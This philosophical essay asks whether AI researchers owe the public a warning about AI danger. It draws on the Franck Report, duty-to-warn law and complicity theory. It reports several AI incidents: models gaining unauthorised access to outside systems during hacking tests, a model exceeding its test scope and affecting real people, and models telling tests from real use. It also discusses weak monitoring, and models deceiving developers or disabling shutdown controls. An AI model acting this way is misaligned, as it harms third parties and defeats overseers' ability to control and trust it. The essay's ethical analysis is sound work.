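The best-known appeal to inside knowledge came from scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (June 1945) argued in *The Franck Report* against using the bomb on Japan without warning. They were a committee of seven from the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck. They described themselves as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" to their own country and every other, "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They therefore felt a duty to urge the government to face the political problems the bomb would create.

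The Franck Report warned above all of a nuclear arms race. It predicted that the race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb, and that other nations might need only three or four years to overcome the American head start. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.) The report proposed that the United States first show the weapon to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

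The Franck Report based the atomic scientists' duty on what they had done as well as what they knew. It said that scientists in the past could disclaim direct responsibility for what people did with their discoveries, but that the atomic scientists could not, because their own success had created far greater dangers than any earlier invention. This reason would not apply to whoever typed the report's six copies, who also learned of a danger unknown to the rest of mankind but had not built the bomb.

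Franck and colleagues did not warn the public either. They wrote their classified report for the Interim Committee, which President Truman had appointed to advise him on the bomb. The committee received it two months before Hiroshima, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan* (2020). The cover carried an Espionage Act notice, Army censors inked out some sentences, and most readers could not see even a censored version until May 1946. Yet the scientists thought that public opinion mattered, and they doubted that Americans would support the first use of such a weapon if they understood its effects. Their example supports a duty to tell someone with the power to act much more than it supports a duty to tell everyone.

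They also saw that secrecy could protect an American lead for a few years at most, because physicists in Britain, France and the Soviet Union already understood the basic facts of nuclear power. Secrecy was far more effective at keeping the American public ignorant than at stopping rivals.

In October 1969, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, killed a young woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. About two months earlier, he had told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he intended to kill her. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they held him only briefly before deciding he was rational and letting him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect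 the intended victim, which can include warning the victim.

In *Tarasoff*, the court based this duty on the therapist's special relationship with his patient, not on knowledge alone. Under the common law, a person who knows that a stranger is in danger usually has no duty to act, and the court left that rule in place. The campus police had also heard about the threat, but the court held that they had no duty to warn the victim because they had no special relationship with her or the killer. A therapist can have the duty even without knowing of the danger, if he should have recognised it by the standards of his profession.

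Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, the same court declined to extend the duty to the public at large. The county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, without saying which one, and he did so within a day. The court found that the county had no duty to warn local families, partly because a general warning would have done little to make parents more careful. Morality need not follow the law here, since it would be strange if a threat to one woman called for a warning and a threat to everyone did not. But the court's doubt about whether general warnings work also applies to posts like Coxon's.

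Climate scientists have made a broader claim. William Ripple and colleagues opened *World Scientists' Warning of a Climate Emergency* (2019), which more than 11,000 scientists signed, by asserting that scientists have a moral obligation to "clearly warn humanity of any catastrophic threat". They gave no argument for the obligation before presenting data on such things as fuel use, meat production and sea ice. Those data were already public, so the duty they had in mind can't rest on secret knowledge. It seems to rest on being a scientist, someone whom other people trust to read the evidence for them, and it would apply to a university researcher who has never seen an unreleased model. If they are right, scientists can owe the public a warning about a danger that anyone could look up, provided that most people have not grasped it.

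### What outsiders cannot see

In June 2025 *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the AI industry, including safety practices and pre-release testing. California then passed SB 53, a law on disclosing catastrophic risks that took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing these risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments. Companies already published much of this information in system cards, the documents on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards that usually accompany its release. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days, and regularly send it a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

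Under these rules, the public learns least about unreleased systems. A company must publish a report only when it releases a model, so it can keep a model for its own use without publishing one. Companies send their summaries about internal use to the state, which may keep them from the public. Companies may also cut trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, as long as they describe the cuts. Even the result that the contractor saw might not count as a reportable incident. The law's definition covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

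Much of the danger may come from AI use that the public cannot see. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, which means that a model acts on goals its developers did not intend. For misalignment that it already knew about or that showed only in certain contexts, the company judged that catastrophic harm was more likely to come from use of its models inside the company than from outside use. It also disclosed an unreleased system, Model 2, that it had no plans to ship. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

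The public version of that report left out important evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal version when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider who read only the public version would have trusted that monitoring too much.

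Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but cut nothing from it, so the public has the reviewers' conclusion about the monitoring, but not the examples. METR's next assessment left a similar gap. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data on how far AI was speeding up its research. It then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers have to take much of that judgement on trust.

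Releasing a model lets outsiders partly catch up with what its developer knows. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated research in a key field. An absence of public reports about Model 2 would not be reassuring, because the public has never used it.

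Outsiders can also tell the public about such things. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident in August 2026, more than two months before Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Outside investigators also provided information about a case in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that OpenAI's own account left most of his important questions unanswered, and he found METR's far more revealing.

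But investigators see unreleased systems only if companies let them in. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined AI agents used inside the companies during a single four-week period. Access can also be limited. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged the model to be roughly in line with earlier trends, based partly on a small amount of further information from Anthropic. The public still depends on the people who work at a company to learn much of what happens there between such investigations.

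Not all inside knowledge calls for a public warning, though. The Next Web also reported that Anthropic had left its bioweapon filters off for a large set of chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. An employee who noticed this at the time could have protected people best by getting the filters switched on. Disclosing the lapse after that would have helped people decide how far to trust Anthropic, but they would no longer have needed a warning about the missing filters.

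### If company leaders already say it

Unlike the directors of the Manhattan Project, who kept its danger secret, AI executives talk publicly about the danger of their work. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that some of the industry's researchers and leaders now think the risk of losing control of AI is urgent enough to justify slowing down soon. Hubinger has publicly estimated the chance of extinction, and Coxon's posts reached an enormous audience. One might conclude that there is nothing left to warn about, since people have already heard of the danger.

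Existing public warnings about AI don't excuse an employee's silence about a specific hazard, even if they make it unnecessary for her to repeat what her chief executive said last week. People who live beneath a volcano know that it may erupt one day, but a seismologist who has seen alarming readings this morning still has something to tell them. A regulator can do little about a general fear but could try to stop the release of a particular model.

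Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, thinks the public discussion lacks facts of this kind. She describes a "massive information asymmetry" between companies and outside scientists. She says the companies' claims about the risk of losing control are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and no company's claims cover all the important questions. Outside scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but stand to gain much less than employees do from moving fast, so she expects them to weigh safety against speed differently. On her view, the public can know that executives are worried without having the information to judge whether they are doing enough.

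New facts can also mislead. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were at all sure which was right. An employee who publishes one frightening graph may cause a false alarm even if the graph is accurate. Her knowledge gives her equally good reasons to speak and to say what else might explain the graph.

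Coxon instead gave testimony about what insiders believe. This testimony can counter the suspicion that talk of extinction is a sales pitch. It contains no information about any model, but it describes beliefs that outsiders cannot observe for themselves.

Its value depends on what the listener already thinks. Suppose she considers it as likely as not that AI executives are sincere about the danger. Suppose also that an employee would report real private fear with a probability of 80% if they were sincere, and 20% if they were not, since she might have fallen for the act herself. By Bayes' theorem, which gives the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, a listener who hears such a report should raise her estimate that the executives are sincere to

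(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

A listener who started out 95% confident would rise only to about 99%. The figures are invented, but similar ones give the same pattern. Testimony about sincerity has the most effect on people who doubt it, and three Anthropic employees have now given it under their own names. A fourth would add little for anyone who followed the story, but the first person to speak from a company whose staff have kept quiet would add more.

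Even the best testimony of this sort is evidence only of what people believe. Sincere people can be wrong, and colleagues who talk every day can all be wrong for the same reason. A listener may be certain that AI researchers are afraid, but to judge whether their fear is justified, she needs the kind of evidence that Cotra wants companies to publish.

### When most researchers know little

Many researchers have no such evidence. Large technical projects divide up the work, and a person who improves one part may never see a safety test of the whole. Most of the workers who enriched uranium for the Manhattan Project at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, learned what they had been making from the news of Hiroshima. They had contributed a great deal to the bomb but could not have warned anyone about it before August 1945.

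Sometimes nobody in a company knows what its own records contain. In July 2026 Anthropic announced three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests. The models had not broken out of a sealed environment; a misconfiguration had given them an internet connection they were not supposed to have. Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a fourth incident, from January, which came to light only in August while staff were gathering transcripts for METR. The company had held evidence of it for about seven months, apparently without anyone there realising. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

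People can also misjudge what they see every day. In its May review, METR criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey about how much its models could do. The sample was small, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and METR's earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. A researcher who tells the public that AI now does most of her job may be honest but inaccurate.

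The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. An evaluator with a reassuring result therefore knows less than she seems to. A worrying result is usually more informative, because a model that disables its shutdown controls in a test has at least shown that it can.

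These limits leave fewer people with anything to warn about, which makes it more important that those few speak. If a company shares a test result with only four employees, the other thousand can't be at fault for keeping quiet about it. The public then depends entirely on those four, and none of them can reasonably assume that somebody else will mention it.

### Who knows enough to owe a warning

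Evaluators, staff who monitor models inside the company, those who prepare its safety reports, and the executives who receive these findings have the most to disclose. When one of them knows of a specific and grave hazard that the company has kept from the public, the general duty of rescue applies to her about as strongly as it applies to anyone. Her knowledge is also a more direct reason to warn the public than some other possible grounds for a duty. Unless she can remove the hazard itself, she can't make up for the public's ignorance by resigning quietly or giving away her salary.

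A pretraining researcher in Coxon's position usually has less to tell the public. She may know how quickly the next model is improving and what her colleagues say in private. Both are worth reporting, and she can often describe her colleagues' general mood without revealing a technical secret or naming anyone. But once others have reported the same things, her knowledge gives her only a weak reason to repeat them. A researcher who has seen neither the safety tests nor the unreleased models, and whose colleagues never discuss the danger, knows little more than an attentive newspaper reader.

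The evaluator and the contractor have read the same result, but she may well be obliged to risk more than he is to make the hazard public. If so, it is because she took a job looking for hazards. As far as knowledge goes, an outside reviewer who reads the examples that Anthropic withheld has the same reason to speak as an employee who reads them, even if the reviewer has never trained a model or owned a share in the company.

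## Does helping to build the danger create a duty?

A driver fastens a ladder to his van's roof with a new strap. The strap has a flaw that no inspection would have found. It snaps on an unlit road, and the ladder falls into the opposite lane. He has not been careless, but he must still drag the ladder onto the verge or, if it is too heavy, stand where oncoming drivers can see him and wave them down.

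The woman in the next car sees the ladder in her headlights. She ought to do something too, since she can prevent a death with little trouble. But suppose it is sleeting, and stopping would make her miss the last ferry home. Most people would think it enough for her to call the police and drive on. They would expect the van driver to stop even if he missed the ferry, because the ladder fell off his van.

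Unlike the contractor who repaired the screens, the pretraining researcher in the invented case helped train the dangerous model. If this makes her like the van driver, she may owe the public a warning even if it requires a greater sacrifice than an easy rescue would, and even if she did nothing wrong in training the model.

### Hazards in the law

American tort law has long separated doing harm from failing to prevent it. A driver must brake for a pedestrian, but a bystander need not pull the pedestrian out of the road. Abraham and Kendrick (2023), in *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty*, argue that even the textbook examples show little real difference between the two. The van driver's case shows why they are hard to separate. If he drives away without a word, he has merely failed to help, like the woman behind him, unless we consider his silence together with the ladder's fall.

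Under section 321 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a person who does something and later realises, or should realise, that it has created an unreasonable risk of physical harm to someone else must take reasonable care to stop the risk from taking effect. This applies even if the person had no reason to expect the risk when they acted. Restatements are the American Law Institute's summaries of the common law, which courts may adopt or reject. Section 39 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm keeps the idea under the title "Duty Based on Prior Conduct Creating a Risk of Physical Harm".

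Courts have been wary of section 321. In *Domagala v. Rolland*, Anderson (2011), writing for the Minnesota Supreme Court, declined to adopt it, noting that other courts had called it vague and over-inclusive. Eric Rolland was landscaping a relative's yard with a skid loader, a small digging machine, when a rock jammed one of the two levers that release the bucket. He released the other lever and shook the bucket while it hung by a single pin. Bradley Domagala came over to help, pulled out the rock and released the jammed lever, and the bucket fell on his foot, costing him three toes. The court held that Rolland owed Domagala reasonable care, which can include a warning, because Rolland's own conduct had created a foreseeable danger. Anderson cited an earlier case in which two drivers who left a hazard on a highway after an accident had to remove it or adequately warn other drivers.

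The opinion also distinguishes two duties that people call a duty to warn. One is a specific legal duty to warn, which a person can breach by silence alone. The other is a duty of reasonable care, under which a jury may excuse his silence if he reduced the danger in some other way.

Manufacturers can also acquire a duty to warn years after a sale. *John A. Lewis vs. Ariens Company* (Cordy, 2001) adopted section 10 of the Restatement (Third) on products liability for Massachusetts. Under section 10, a seller must warn people after a sale if a reasonable seller would. A reasonable seller would do so if it knew, or should have known, that the product posed a substantial risk, if it could identify people who were probably unaware of the risk and reach them with a warning they could act on, and if the risk was great enough to justify the trouble. John Lewis had lost four fingers in 1988 to a snow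 blower that Ariens made in 1966 and that he bought second-hand in 1982. His claim failed because he did not own a snow blower when studies described the dangers of such machines in 1971 and 1975, and the company could not reasonably have been expected to trace him later.

An AI company that discovered after release that its model could disable its own shutdown controls would meet most of these conditions. It would not have to trace anybody, because the whole public would be at risk. The lower court in Lewis's case accepted that a manufacturer might have to warn through the internet and the press if a danger were urgent enough and affected enough people. The hardest condition to meet is that people must be able to act on the warning, since a member of the public can't switch off a model as she would a snow blower. Section 10 also applies only to sellers, not their engineers, and only once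 a product is on the market. It is a legal precedent for the idea that makers must monitor what they have made, but it can't establish that a particular researcher owes anyone a warning about an unreleased model.

### Why a contributor may have to give up more

The philosophers Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland argued in *How Much for the Child?* that rescue ordinarily requires only a moderate sacrifice, but they think that people who contributed to the danger must give up more. Their book *Responding to Global Poverty* distinguishes three ways of being involved in a harm. A person who pushes a boulder onto someone does harm. A person who moves a car that was blocking the boulder's path enables harm, as does a country that knowingly sells a dictator the weapons he uses on his people. A person who watches the boulder roll allows harm. Barry and Øverland think the duties are heaviest for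 those who do harm, lighter for those who enable it and lightest for those who allow it.

Most AI researchers would be enablers under this scheme. A pretraining researcher gives her company the means to release a dangerous model, and the catastrophe she fears would require further steps by the company, users or the model itself.

Barry and Øverland explain the difference through the idea of "giving rise to cost". A person gives rise to cost when her actions, or even her mere presence, leave someone else deprived of something. In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Barry (2019) says the victim can tell her that he would be doing well if she had not been around. Barry compares two people at a swimming pool. One negligently knocks a stranger into the water, and must make very large sacrifices if nothing less will save him. The other hears what might be someone struggling and negligently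 fails to look. Barry thinks the second person has also done wrong but need not sacrifice as much to put it right.

In the pool case, the person who knocks the stranger in is at fault, so the case does not show what a blameless contributor owes. Pavlakos (2017), in a review of *Responding to Global Poverty*, points out that the book is mainly about innocent contributors, including people who take permissible risks. In one example, someone turns on a switch and starts a fire next door because a storm has damaged the wiring. Barry and Øverland hold that such people must bear substantial costs, since they cannot claim to be uninvolved. Pavlakos is not convinced that cost can explain the distinction between doing, enabling and allowing, because we must already know who caused what to work out who gave rise to a cost. This is a fair objection to the explanation, but it doesn't undermine the judgement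 that the van driver should miss the ferry.

Burri and Christie offer a different explanation in *On the enforceability of poverty-related responsibilities*, using two cases about a mudslide. In the first, a bystander could run to warn a village but might be buried on the way. She is not required to go. In the second, the slide will kill two villagers only if she crosses a certain passage now, but a murderer will catch her if she waits. They report that most moral philosophers think she must wait, even though she will die. Burri and Christie explain the difference by appealing to autonomy: a ban on killing people leaves most of a person's life open to her, while an unlimited duty to help people would take up all of it.

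This is a problem for anyone who wants to base a duty to warn on contribution. In the second case, the woman has to refrain from acting. The analogous demand on an AI researcher is to stop building, however much it hurts her career. But a public warning is a positive act, like running to the village, and the argument from autonomy seems to limit how much she can be required to sacrifice to give one.

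The argument still allows a heavier duty if a person could have avoided it. Someone who took a job at a frontier AI company in 2026, after its leaders had spoken of extinction, could have worked elsewhere. Because her duty came with that choice, it does not take over her life as an unlimited duty to help would. The van driver with the faulty strap had no such warning, so a heavier duty for him has to rest on fairness. The ladder will burden someone, and it seems fairer for him to stand in the sleet than for a stranger to drive into the ladder.

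To take invented figures, suppose a bystander must give up at most £1,000 to save a stranger's life, while a person who put the stranger in danger must give up as much as £50,000. If a warning would cost £20,000 in lost pay, the researcher must give it, but the contractor may keep quiet. Barry and Øverland call such a limit the required cost. They add that even a person with a high required cost may not have to bear it when the effort would probably fail or make things worse. So a researcher with a strong duty to warn need not ruin herself to give a warning that would probably be ignored.

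### Before anyone has been hurt

A rectificatory duty is a duty to repair or prevent harm that one's own conduct has caused or made more likely. Researchers can have such a duty even though the catastrophe has not happened and may never happen. The van driver's duty to warn traffic begins when his ladder lands on the road, and it matters most before the first car arrives. Even if no car passes all night, he was right to stand there. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, so researchers would have to fulfil any duty of this kind beforehand.

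A better objection is that the ladder is not on the road yet. The superintelligence that Coxon fears does not exist, so a researcher who shares that fear should not help build it, just as someone still loading the van should leave the ladder at home. That is right about work she has not yet done, but some of her work is finished. Each model makes the next one easier to build, methods spread to rivals, and a company that pulls ahead gives the others a reason to hurry. If her fears are correct, three years of such work have already raised the chance of a catastrophe, and leaving tomorrow would not fully undo the increase.

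It is often unclear how much a researcher's work has raised the chance of harm. A person who made large models train much faster can be fairly sure that she brought superintelligence closer. Someone who improved a translation app has little more reason to think she did so than the app's users have to think they did. Researchers need some reason to believe they have made harm more likely before they can have a duty, on that ground, to head it off.

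### Michael Davis's complicity theory

The philosopher Michael Davis bases whistleblowing on contribution of a narrower kind. He observes that whistleblowers are usually deeply involved in what they reveal, and thinks their obligation comes from "complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm", in a passage that Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes. According to the theory that Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, put forward, a person must reveal what she knows to the public, or to someone who can act on its behalf, when six conditions hold:

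1. What she would reveal comes from her work for an organisation.
2. She is a voluntary member of the organisation.
3. She believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing.
4. She believes that her work for it will contribute to the wrong, more or less directly, if she does not go public.
5. She is justified in both beliefs.
6. Both beliefs are true.

None of the six conditions concerns documents or the chance of success, and none excuses a person who would lose a lot by speaking. In the invented case, the evaluator seems to meet all six. Her company is about to release a dangerous model while hiding the danger, and if she says nothing, her tests will help it pass as a company that checks its products. The contractor is not a member of the company and contributes nothing to the wrong, so he has no duty under this theory, though he may have one as a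 rescuer.

Davis took the standard theory chiefly from De George. He argued for his own theory by finding three paradoxes in the standard one, and he used "paradox" to mean a conflict between the theory and what we know about real whistleblowers.

The standard theory rests on the duty of easy rescue, as the business ethics website Ethics Sage also describes it. That duty covers rescues that demand little of the rescuer, but whistleblowers often lose their jobs and their friends. The paradox of burden is that the theory therefore seems not to apply to the people it is meant to describe.

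The paradox of missing harm is that the standard theory requires a serious harm to prevent, but many whistleblowers reveal frauds or deceptions that cause no such harm. The paradox of failure is that whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm even when there is one. Davis's main example was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. Boisjoly had opposed the January 1986 launch because cold weather could stop the rockets' rubber seals from working. The shuttle broke apart, and all seven people aboard had died by the time he testified to the presidential commission on the disaster, so his testimony could not save them.

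Kline (2006), in *On complicity theory*, replied that the paradoxes rest on misunderstanding the standard account or misreading model cases such as Challenger and the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. This reply has merit. De George's conditions state when an employee must speak. They do not imply that everyone who speaks has met them, so a whistleblower who suffers heavily for it may simply have done more than her duty. The Pinto case did involve harm, since people burned to death. And although Boisjoly's testimony came too late for the Challenger crew, other crews were going to fly on shuttles with the same kind of rocket.

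Kline's main objection to Davis is that complicity cannot explain why governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers, even though a disclosure may damage a company's reputation and lead to losses for its employees and shareholders. If whistleblowing were mainly a way to avoid one's own complicity, other people would have little reason to support it despite this harm. Davis could answer that society's reason to support an act can differ from a person's reason to perform it. For example, a father must feed his daughter because she is his daughter, while the state helps him because it wants children to be fed.

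For AI researchers the third condition is a bigger problem. Suppose that building frontier AI is very risky but not wrong, perhaps because others would build it less carefully. Then the theory would apply only to a separate wrong, such as hiding a test result, and not to the building itself. *Obligatory Whistleblowing* (Boot, 2019), for instance, bases civil servants' obligation to report government wrongdoing on their complicity in it. But on this theory a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and approves of her employer would have no duty to disclose her estimate, while a colleague with the same estimate who condemned the employer might. That is odd if the public needs to hear the estimate. Someone could answer that exposing eight billion people to such a risk is always wrong, in which case nearly the whole industry meets the condition. This claim depends on what people may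 demand of those who put them at risk, and the fact that researchers contribute to the risk isn't enough to establish it.

The theory also excludes people who have left the firm. According to a summary of Davis's later work on CIO Wiki, an online reference for managers, only a current insider can blow the whistle on a firm. Coxon explained his resignation as he left, and it would be strange if he had owed the public a warning on his last morning at Anthropic but not that evening. The principle behind section 321 has neither of these gaps. It depends only on whether a person created a risk, so the van driver still has his duty after selling the van.

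### Forty thousand deaths or fewer than one

Suppose that two thousand people build a system with a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 0.01 = 80,000,000,

and an equal share for each builder is

80,000,000 / 2,000 = 40,000.

A researcher who thinks of herself as answerable for 40,000 deaths in expectation will feel that she owes the world a great deal. But suppose she resigned. The company has a long queue of applicants and would fill her post within weeks. If the delay lowered the chance of catastrophe by one in ten billion, her resignation would save

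8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000,000 = 0.8

lives in expectation. If her replacement were just as good and started the next day, it would save none, and if he were more reckless than she is, her leaving would make things worse.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued against the idea that each person's effect is her share of the total. Suppose a hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. You are one of the four, but you could leave to save ten other people on your own, and a fifth person would take your place. Leaving is better, because 110 people would live instead of 100. Counting shares gives the opposite answer, because it credits you with saving 25 people if you stay and only ten if you leave. The figure of 40,000 is misleading in the same way. It would fall to 20,000 if the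 company doubled its staff and produced the same system, though no researcher would have behaved any better.

Parfit thought it a mistake to look only at the effect of each act by itself. If two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him, neither shooter makes a difference to whether he dies, but together they kill him. Parfit concluded that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

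A replaceable researcher is in a slightly different position, because her replacement has not done anything yet. Barry gives a closer case, in which Jill shoots Bob, and Andy's shot would have hit him if she had missed. Jill has harmed Bob, and the fact that Andy would have hit him doesn't excuse her. Holly Lawford-Smith, one of the critics Barry answers, denies that affluent individuals usually enable harm to the poor merely because their acts do so in combination with other people's. Barry replies with an example in which ten people vote on whether to hire a man to break a rival's legs, and eight vote in favour. None of the eight votes was necessary, but all eight voters are responsible for the broken legs.

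Participation is the central idea of Christopher Kutz's book *Complicity* (2000). One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. So many planes took part that no single airman made a significant difference to the firestorm, but Kutz holds that each was accountable for what they did together because each intentionally took part. Two thousand people who set out to train a model together fit this description better than people who independently tip waste into the same river. The comparison is imperfect because the airmen meant to bomb a city, while the researchers mean to build something useful and intentionally take a risk together in doing so.

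A researcher can use her marginal effect to judge whether resigning would make anyone safer, and her participation to judge whether she is partly responsible for the danger and so can't treat it as a bystander would. She can't judge either from the figure of 40,000, and nobody should use it to work out how much a researcher must sacrifice.

Barry thinks the duty is weaker when a person's contribution makes no difference. In one of his examples, ten people are about to put waste into a river, and half of it would be enough to poison Sally, who lives downstream. Susan, one of the ten, knows that Sally will die whether or not she adds her waste. Susan may add it if doing so would save two other people, but she could not if Sally's life depended on her. Anne Polkamp objects that in very large groups, reasons not to join in become too easy to outweigh. Barry answers that Susan must still put up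 with considerable inconvenience to avoid joining in. If she would lose her job by refusing, she may be justified in adding her waste, but she would still owe Sally compensation. A researcher who stays in her job because her family needs the salary may be justified in the same way and still owe something to the people she helps to endanger. She can't compensate them after a catastrophe, but she can warn them of the danger beforehand.

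Her warning is also harder to replace than her work. When she leaves, her company will advertise for somebody to train models, but not for somebody to tell the public what she saw.

### Researchers who think they make things safer

Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes the race to superintelligence. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) urges people to "say what they actually believe about AI dangers, loudly and often". His evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly, though most elected officials declined to comment. Soares thinks timid warnings fail because they look suspicious. His example is SB 1047, a failed Californian bill that, as he describes it, more or less asked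 AI companies for annual safety reports. He says people who really thought everyone was about to die would have asked for more.

Soares was giving advice about honesty and persuasion, and one early respondent agreed with him about how to voice concerns but did not accept that people always should. Still, his examples bear on what a warning has to contain. He criticises people who fear superintelligence and talk instead about terrorists making bioweapons, so that their warning omits the danger they fear.

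In the discussion under the post, one reader wanted the public to condemn the people who build AI as evil until they left their companies and blew the whistle. A researcher who improves AI systems at Anthropic disagreed. He believed that his work reduced the risk of extinction on balance, though he put the chance that it was a terrible mistake at around 25%. He argued that people don't violate a moral rule just by taking such a job if they don't expect it to do harm. Another reader answered that a person can be responsible for clearing up a mess he made in good faith. If you campaign for a politician you think is honest, and he turns out to be a disaster, you bear some responsibility for what follows.

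That last reply is close to section 321, and it shows that much of the quarrel was beside the point, because whether AI researchers owe the public something is a separate question from whether they are bad people. The van driver, for example, can owe something without being a bad person.

The Anthropic researcher's own defence is harder to answer. If his work really lowers the overall risk, people would be in more danger without him, and on Barry and Øverland's definition he doesn't seem to have given rise to cost. But suppose a lorry driver swerves to avoid a school bus and spills timber across the road. He was right to swerve, and the road is safer than it would have been, but he must still put out a warning triangle because he put the timber there. Likewise, a researcher may be justified in building a dangerous system to keep worse people from building it first, and still owe a warning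 about it. Her justification also depends on a guess about what rivals would otherwise do. Someone who thinks that guess has a one-in-four chance of being badly wrong has a strong reason to let other people examine it.

Soares describes a researcher who could meet this duty without resigning, by telling the people she endangers what she thinks. She says that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence and that ideally every AI company would shut down, but that she is building it anyway because she expects to do better than the next person. Soares calls her statement courageous, if she means it, and her action perhaps a bit cowardly.

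Safety researchers can more plausibly say that they don't contribute to the danger at all. In the same discussion, an alignment researcher at OpenAI wrote that he worked there because he took the risk seriously. Much safety research reduces the danger, but some of it also speeds up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, came partly from safety researchers. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers they would rate highly. It made chatbots helpful enough to sell. An evaluator whose tests allow a company to release a model has contributed to the release, even if she has also made the model safer. A researcher who studies how to detect deception in models has contributed very little if nobody uses her results to release a product. If she owes the public more than the contractor does, it is probably because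 of her job rather than her share in the danger.

### Work published long ago

In a 1986 paper, Geoffrey Hinton helped popularise backpropagation, the method by which neural networks learn from their errors. When he left Google in May 2023, he told *The New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. He said he consoled himself with the usual excuse that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

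Davis's theory gives Hinton no duty, since he was no longer an insider, and it is hard to see how his early papers could make him a participant in what AI companies do forty years later. The second half of section 321 fits him well, because it covers people who had no reason to foresee the risk when they acted. Researchers can't withdraw work they published long ago, as Hinton could not withdraw backpropagation, so a duty to prevent the harm can't be a duty to stop, and a warning is one of the few things they can still offer.

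But if Hinton owes a warning for this reason, so may almost everyone whose work made modern AI possible, including the engineers who designed graphics chips for computer games and the mathematicians who invented calculus. The danger might have come later without either group, so giving rise to cost is too loose a test by itself. It seems reasonable to also require that the contribution be substantial and that it lead to the danger through its ordinary use rather than through a long series of other people's inventions. Hinton's later work on large neural networks, some of it for Google, meets these conditions more easily than his 1986 paper. The university researcher in the invented case also meets them, because her method went straight into the dangerous model. Once she learns of the test result, she has more reason to speak up than the contractor.

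Time may also weaken the duty. Ariens owed no warning to a man who bought one of its machines sixteen years after it was made, partly because the company had no practical way to find him. Hinton would not have had that excuse, because he could easily have reached the public through newspaper interviews.

### Why warn instead of stopping?

The obvious first step for a person who thinks her work may kill people is to stop, and a warning can look like a poor substitute. In another case that Anderson cites, a golfer on a practice range was driving balls towards a caddie. The court said that he should have warned the caddie or stopped until the caddie was safe. A shout would have been enough because the caddie could move out of the way, which the public can't do with a superintelligence.

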